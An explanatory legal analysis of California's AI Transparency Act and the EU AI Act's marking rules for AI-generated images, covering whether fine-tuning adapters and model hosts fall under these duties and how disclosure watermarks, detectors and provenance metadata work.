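The California AI Transparency Act, passed in 2024, covers anyone who produces a generative AI system open to the public in California with more than 1,000,000 monthly visitors or users. CalMatters' *AB 853* (2025), a record of a bill amending the Act, summarises the main duties. The provider must offer a free tool that lets people check whether its system made or altered a picture, video or recording. It must also put a hidden mark, called a latent disclosure, in the pictures, video and audio the system makes. The mark must be permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove, as far as technically feasible.

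Section 22757.3 of California's Business and Professions Code requires the hidden mark to convey the provider's name, the system's name and version, the time and date, and a unique identifier. The mark can contain these details or link to a permanent web page that does. Providers must also let users add a visible label.

When a large provider licenses its system to another company, the contract must require the licensee to preserve the system's ability to make the disclosures. If the provider learns that a licensee has removed that ability, the provider must revoke the licence within 96 hours. The licensee must then stop using the system, and California's Attorney General or a local government lawyer can ask a court to enforce that requirement.

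This duty to stop comes from the statute, so it doesn't depend on whether copyright protects the weights. But it applies only to licensees, and revocation doesn't disable the files people already have.

A provider that breaks the Act owes $5,000 for each violation, and each day counts as a new one, so 30 days of missing marks could cost $150,000. Only the Attorney General, city attorneys and county counsel can sue for the penalty, which leaves out illustrators and adapter makers even if a missing mark made a picture harder to trace.

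The Act was due to take effect on 1 January 2026. AB 853, enacted in October 2025, moved the date to 2 August 2026 and added rules for hosting platforms, large online platforms and camera makers.

### Whether an adapter is a generative AI system

From 1 January 2027, a hosting platform may not "knowingly make available a GenAI system" that doesn't place the disclosures described in section 22757.3, according to the text in AGORA's *California AB 853 (California AI Transparency Act)* (2025). A hosting platform is a site or app that offers a generative system's source code or weights for download, free or paid. Civitai and Hugging Face seem to qualify.

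The Act defines a GenAI system as AI that can generate synthetic content resembling its training data. Inkwash, the imaginary ink-style adapter, can't generate anything without Stable Diffusion, so it is not a GenAI system under the ordinary meaning of that definition.

A prosecutor could answer that Stable Diffusion's weights also need software to draw anything, yet the definition of a hosting platform expressly mentions weights. But that software is generic, and the base model's weights hold nearly everything the system has learned about turning a prompt into a picture. An adapter holds only changes to those weights. The prosecutor would have a much easier case if Inkwash's maker merged the adapter into Stable Diffusion and uploaded the result, because that file is a complete model.

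If adapters fall outside the definition, a site could comply by checking only its base models and merges, and still offer an adapter that stops a base model from marking its images. An earlier version of AB 853 would have banned tools designed mainly to remove latent disclosures, but legislators dropped the ban.

AB 853 is also unclear about small models. Section 22757.3 requires disclosures only from providers whose systems have more than a million monthly users. The hosting rule could mean that a site must refuse every generative system without the marks, or only those whose providers have a duty to include them. The first reading would threaten many community-made models, while the second would affect few. The second would also be hard to apply to models that people run at home, because their monthly users are difficult to count.

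### What a host has to know

Legislators added the word "knowingly" while revising the bill, so a host presumably has to know both that it is offering the system and that the system doesn't make the disclosures. A model page stating that the pictures carry no watermark would be good evidence of that knowledge, as would a complaint that included sample pictures and the results from the provider's own detection tool.

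Stable Diffusion is a harder example because the accompanying software adds its original watermark, and users can skip that step. People who run a model-sharing site almost certainly know this. Whether they are knowingly offering an unmarked system may depend on whether "system" means the weights alone or the weights plus the developer's software.

The rule gives hosts a reason not to test models, because testing could give them the knowledge that makes them liable. In the Medusa case in Shanghai, by contrast, the platform's screening counted in its favour. A host in California would still be unwise to rely on ignorance, since American courts often treat people who deliberately avoid learning a fact as if they knew it.

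The size of the penalty is uncertain too. The rule that counts each day as a new violation lists large providers, large online platforms and camera makers, but not hosting platforms. A host that knowingly offered 100 unmarked systems might owe $500,000 if each system counts as one violation, and far more if each download counts.

### Who has to mark pictures in the EU

Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires providers of systems that generate images, video, audio or text to mark the output in a machine-readable format and make it detectable as AI-generated. The marking must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable, as far as technically feasible. Unlike California's Act, Article 50(2) has no minimum number of users. Fines can reach €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, according to Faegre Drinker's *EU AI Act Commission Confirms Transparency Code of Practice as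 Adequate* (2026).

The EU duty to mark AI-generated images applies from 2 August 2026 to new systems and from 2 December 2026 to those already on the market, according to the European Commission's web page *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments, gave existing systems the extra four months. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to Ughi e Nunziante's *Nota Informativa ANES AI Act obblighi dal 2 agosto 2026* (2026).

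The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain who counts as a provider. They aren't binding, but regulators are likely to follow them. A company that modifies an existing system, for example with new training data, and puts it into service under its own name becomes the provider of a new system. A company that did this in October 2026 would therefore have had no grace period, however old the original system was.

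Article 50 of the EU AI Act covers AI systems, not models as such. Open-source systems are not exempt from it, but free and open-source components are, unless they constitute an AI system "in part or in whole". A freely shared adapter looks like such a component, although the words "in part" make this arguable. If its licence bans redistribution, it probably isn't open source under the Act, and its maker would have to rely on the argument that an adapter is not a system.

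The table shows the probable results for three ways of publishing Inkwash.

| How the maker publishes Inkwash | California | EU |
|---|---|---|
| As an adapter file | Probably no breach by the host | Probably no marking duty |
| Merged into a complete model for download | The host may be liable if it knows that the model adds no marks | Probably no marking duty for the weights alone, but a ready-to-use program would be covered |
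| Through the maker's own image service | The maker must mark the pictures if the service has more than 1,000,000 monthly users | The maker must mark the pictures, however few users there are |

Civitai's online generator belongs in the last row, with Civitai in the maker's place. If Civitai offers the generator in the EU, the company has to mark every picture, whichever adapter the user chooses. It can add the mark after generation, so it doesn't need the adapter makers' cooperation.

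The rules are much harder to apply to pictures made at home. Suppose someone downloads Stable Diffusion from one site and Inkwash from another, then runs them with a free program. The two suppliers can each say they provided only a component, and the program's developer may say the same. The guidelines exempt people who generate pictures for purely personal purposes from the separate duty to label deepfakes, even if they post the pictures on social media. An unmarked picture could therefore spread online without anyone clearly having broken the law.

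### The final Code and open-weight models

*Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026) sets out detailed ways to comply with Article 50. The Code is voluntary, but the Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have judged it adequate, and signing it makes compliance easier to demonstrate. The European Commission's (2026) list, updated on 18 November, has 103 signatories to the section for providers, including Black Forest Labs, which makes the FLUX image models, and the image service PixAi. Stability AI, Civitai and Hugging Face are not on the list, though Article 50 applies to providers whether or not they sign.

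Signatories that generate images must normally use at least two kinds of mark. The first is metadata (information attached to the file) with a digital signature that reveals tampering. The second is an invisible watermark in the image itself, which can survive when a website removes the metadata.

The signature is less trustworthy when the generator runs on a user's own computer, because the user could extract the secret signing key from the software and use it to sign false information. The Code therefore relaxes its rules on protecting keys where local use makes secure handling impossible.

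The *First draft of the Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-generated Content* (2025) took a firmer approach to open-weight models, whose weights people can download. According to JD Supra's *EU AI Act*, it suggested that their developers build marks into the weights during training, to help businesses that use the models comply.

The final Code has no separate marking rule for open weights. It only encourages developers of generative models to build in watermarks, and it defines "encouraged" as purely voluntary. Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026) also describes the requirements for models as softer than before.

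Open-source developers also have a lighter duty on removal. Most signatories must prohibit users from deliberately removing metadata marks, but developers of open-source systems or models need only include a warning in the documentation. No signatory may offer or promote a tool for circumventing the marks, a rule close to the ban that California's legislators dropped.

The Code has no special procedure for people who fine-tune a model. If they become the provider of a new system, they must ensure that its pictures carry working marks. They can rely on the base model developer's watermark and test results, but they remain responsible if the mark fails.

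Testing the watermark only in the original model may not be enough, because further training can weaken it, as it did with AquaLoRA. Adding an adapter should do less damage to a watermark in the decoder, such as Stable Signature's, because most adapters don't change the decoder. A thief could replace the decoder, but a business trying to comply with the law has no reason to, so a decoder watermark could still be a good choice for disclosing that images are AI-generated.

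### What the marks contain

An AI-disclosure mark and an ownership watermark can use the same technology, but they contain different information.

| | California's hidden mark | EU Code | AuthenLoRA or LoRA-Key |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI origin | Yes | Yes | Only by implication |
| System and company | Required | Encouraged | No |
| Time | Required | Required in signed metadata where the system has a clock | No |
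| Identifying number | Required | Not required | Yes, for a maker, adapter or customer |
| Training pictures | No | No | No |
| Who can check it | The public | Usually the public | Whoever holds the private decoder |

California's mark could still help an illustrator who finds a suspicious picture. If the mark shows which service made the picture and when, the illustrator knows where to complain and which records to request in a lawsuit. Those records might identify the adapter, but the illustrator would still have to prove what its maker trained it on.

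Signatories to the Code must also try to keep existing metadata marks on pictures that people upload for their systems to transform. If a mark includes an illustrator's name, this might preserve the name when someone asks a service to redraw the picture. It wouldn't have helped Austin Beaulier, because his complaint against Meta was about information lost when files were prepared for training.

A 48-bit watermark can hold only six letters at eight bits each, which is too few to spell out the details California requires. It could instead hold a number that links to a web page, though reading the number exactly would be difficult.

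An adapter maker who already knows the message can accept up to seven wrong bits. A public tool that looks up a different number for every picture needs all 48 to be right. If errors are independent, AuthenLoRA's bit accuracy of 98.9 per cent means that the whole number would survive in

0.989⁴⁸ ≈ 59% of unaltered pictures

and its accuracy of 95.3 per cent after distortions would reduce this to about 10 per cent. Extra bits for correcting errors would help, but AuthenLoRA reads longer messages less accurately. It would be easier to give each system one number and let the tool choose the closest match from a register. The unique identifier and the time would then have to be somewhere else, such as the metadata.

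### Whether one detector could serve both purposes

Each signatory to the Code has to provide a detector for its own marks. Someone with an unfamiliar picture might therefore have to try dozens of detectors, so the Code requires signatories to make their watermark detectors work together by 2 February 2027. They can do this in several ways:

- adopt a standard method of sending a picture to the right detector and interpreting the result
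- put a publicly readable signpost in each picture that shows which detector to use
- join other signatories in running a shared detector
- use another solution that works comparably well.

A signpost could also reduce false alarms. With 48-bit messages and a threshold of 41 matching bits, running the detectors of 100 providers would wrongly flag about 31 in a million unmarked pictures, assuming random bits. If the signpost indicated which one detector to run, the rate would be about 0.3 in a million, not counting errors in reading the signpost. A false match could cause an illustrator's hand-drawn picture to be labelled as AI-generated.

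The same website could also check ownership, but using the same decoder would be risky. The Code requires public access to the detector when the public may see a system's pictures, whereas LoRA-Key relies on a private detector. The Code encourages limits on the number of requests, which would slow a copyist trying to remove the mark but would not stop one who needed only a few checks.

A safer design would have two stages. A public tool would read the signpost and report only that the picture came from AI. In an ownership dispute, a neutral verifier would run the maker's registered decoder and give the result to the parties. The Code does not require the second stage, so makers would have to persuade a platform or industry group to provide it.

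The picture would probably need two watermarks, one for each stage. The experiment with doubly marked pictures suggests that two can coexist, and the Code requires that a signpost or other interoperability solution not weaken other watermarks. But AuthenLoRA and LoRA-Key haven't been tested with a disclosure watermark, so their published accuracy may not apply to pictures that carry both.

Metadata can more easily hold both an AI disclosure and an ownership claim. The Code encourages signatories to keep sensitive details that users ask to add separate from the AI disclosure. According to CEPIC's *European AI Office releases Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, this supports using a separate section of a record in C2PA, a widely used format for signed information about a file's origin. One program could then display the AI disclosure and the claimed owner together. The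 signature would show who made the ownership claim and whether anyone had altered it, but not whether the claim was true.

California's rules for large online platforms favour standard formats for recording a picture's origin. From 1 January 2027, social media, file-sharing and similar sites with more than 2 million monthly users must detect and display information about a picture's origin if it follows widely adopted standards. They also may not knowingly remove such information if it concerns the system that produced the picture and not a particular user. An adapter maker's private watermark doesn't follow these standards, so a platform can ignore it or erase it while compressing the picture.

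### What naming individual makers would cost in privacy

California's Act distinguishes information about a system from information about a person. "Personal provenance data" includes any unique device, system or service information that someone could reasonably associate with a particular user. The free detection tools that large providers offer must not reveal this data.

A watermark message shared by everyone who downloads Inkwash reveals little about any one of them. But if AuthenLoRA gives each customer a different message, a public detector that displays the customer's number could identify someone who posted a political cartoon anonymously.

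A public detector could also harm adapter makers. LoRA-Key puts the same message in all of a maker's adapters, so anyone using the detector could link files that the maker had published under different names. A professional illustrator who also publishes adult adapters under a pseudonym might reasonably prefer to give up the watermark.

Under the Code, detection services must delete submitted pictures immediately after checking them and may not collect more personal data than they need, apart from limited exceptions such as preventing abuse. These rules protect the person who requests a check more than the person whose number is in the picture.

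Random numbers would give makers and customers some protection if the public tool didn't display the numbers and a separate register held the names. The register's operator could release a name only after a court order or a well-supported complaint. But EU data protection law would still treat the numbers as personal data in the operator's hands, and a leak could identify everyone in the register. The operator would also have to check identities, which would cost money and might deter hobbyists who don't want to give their real names.
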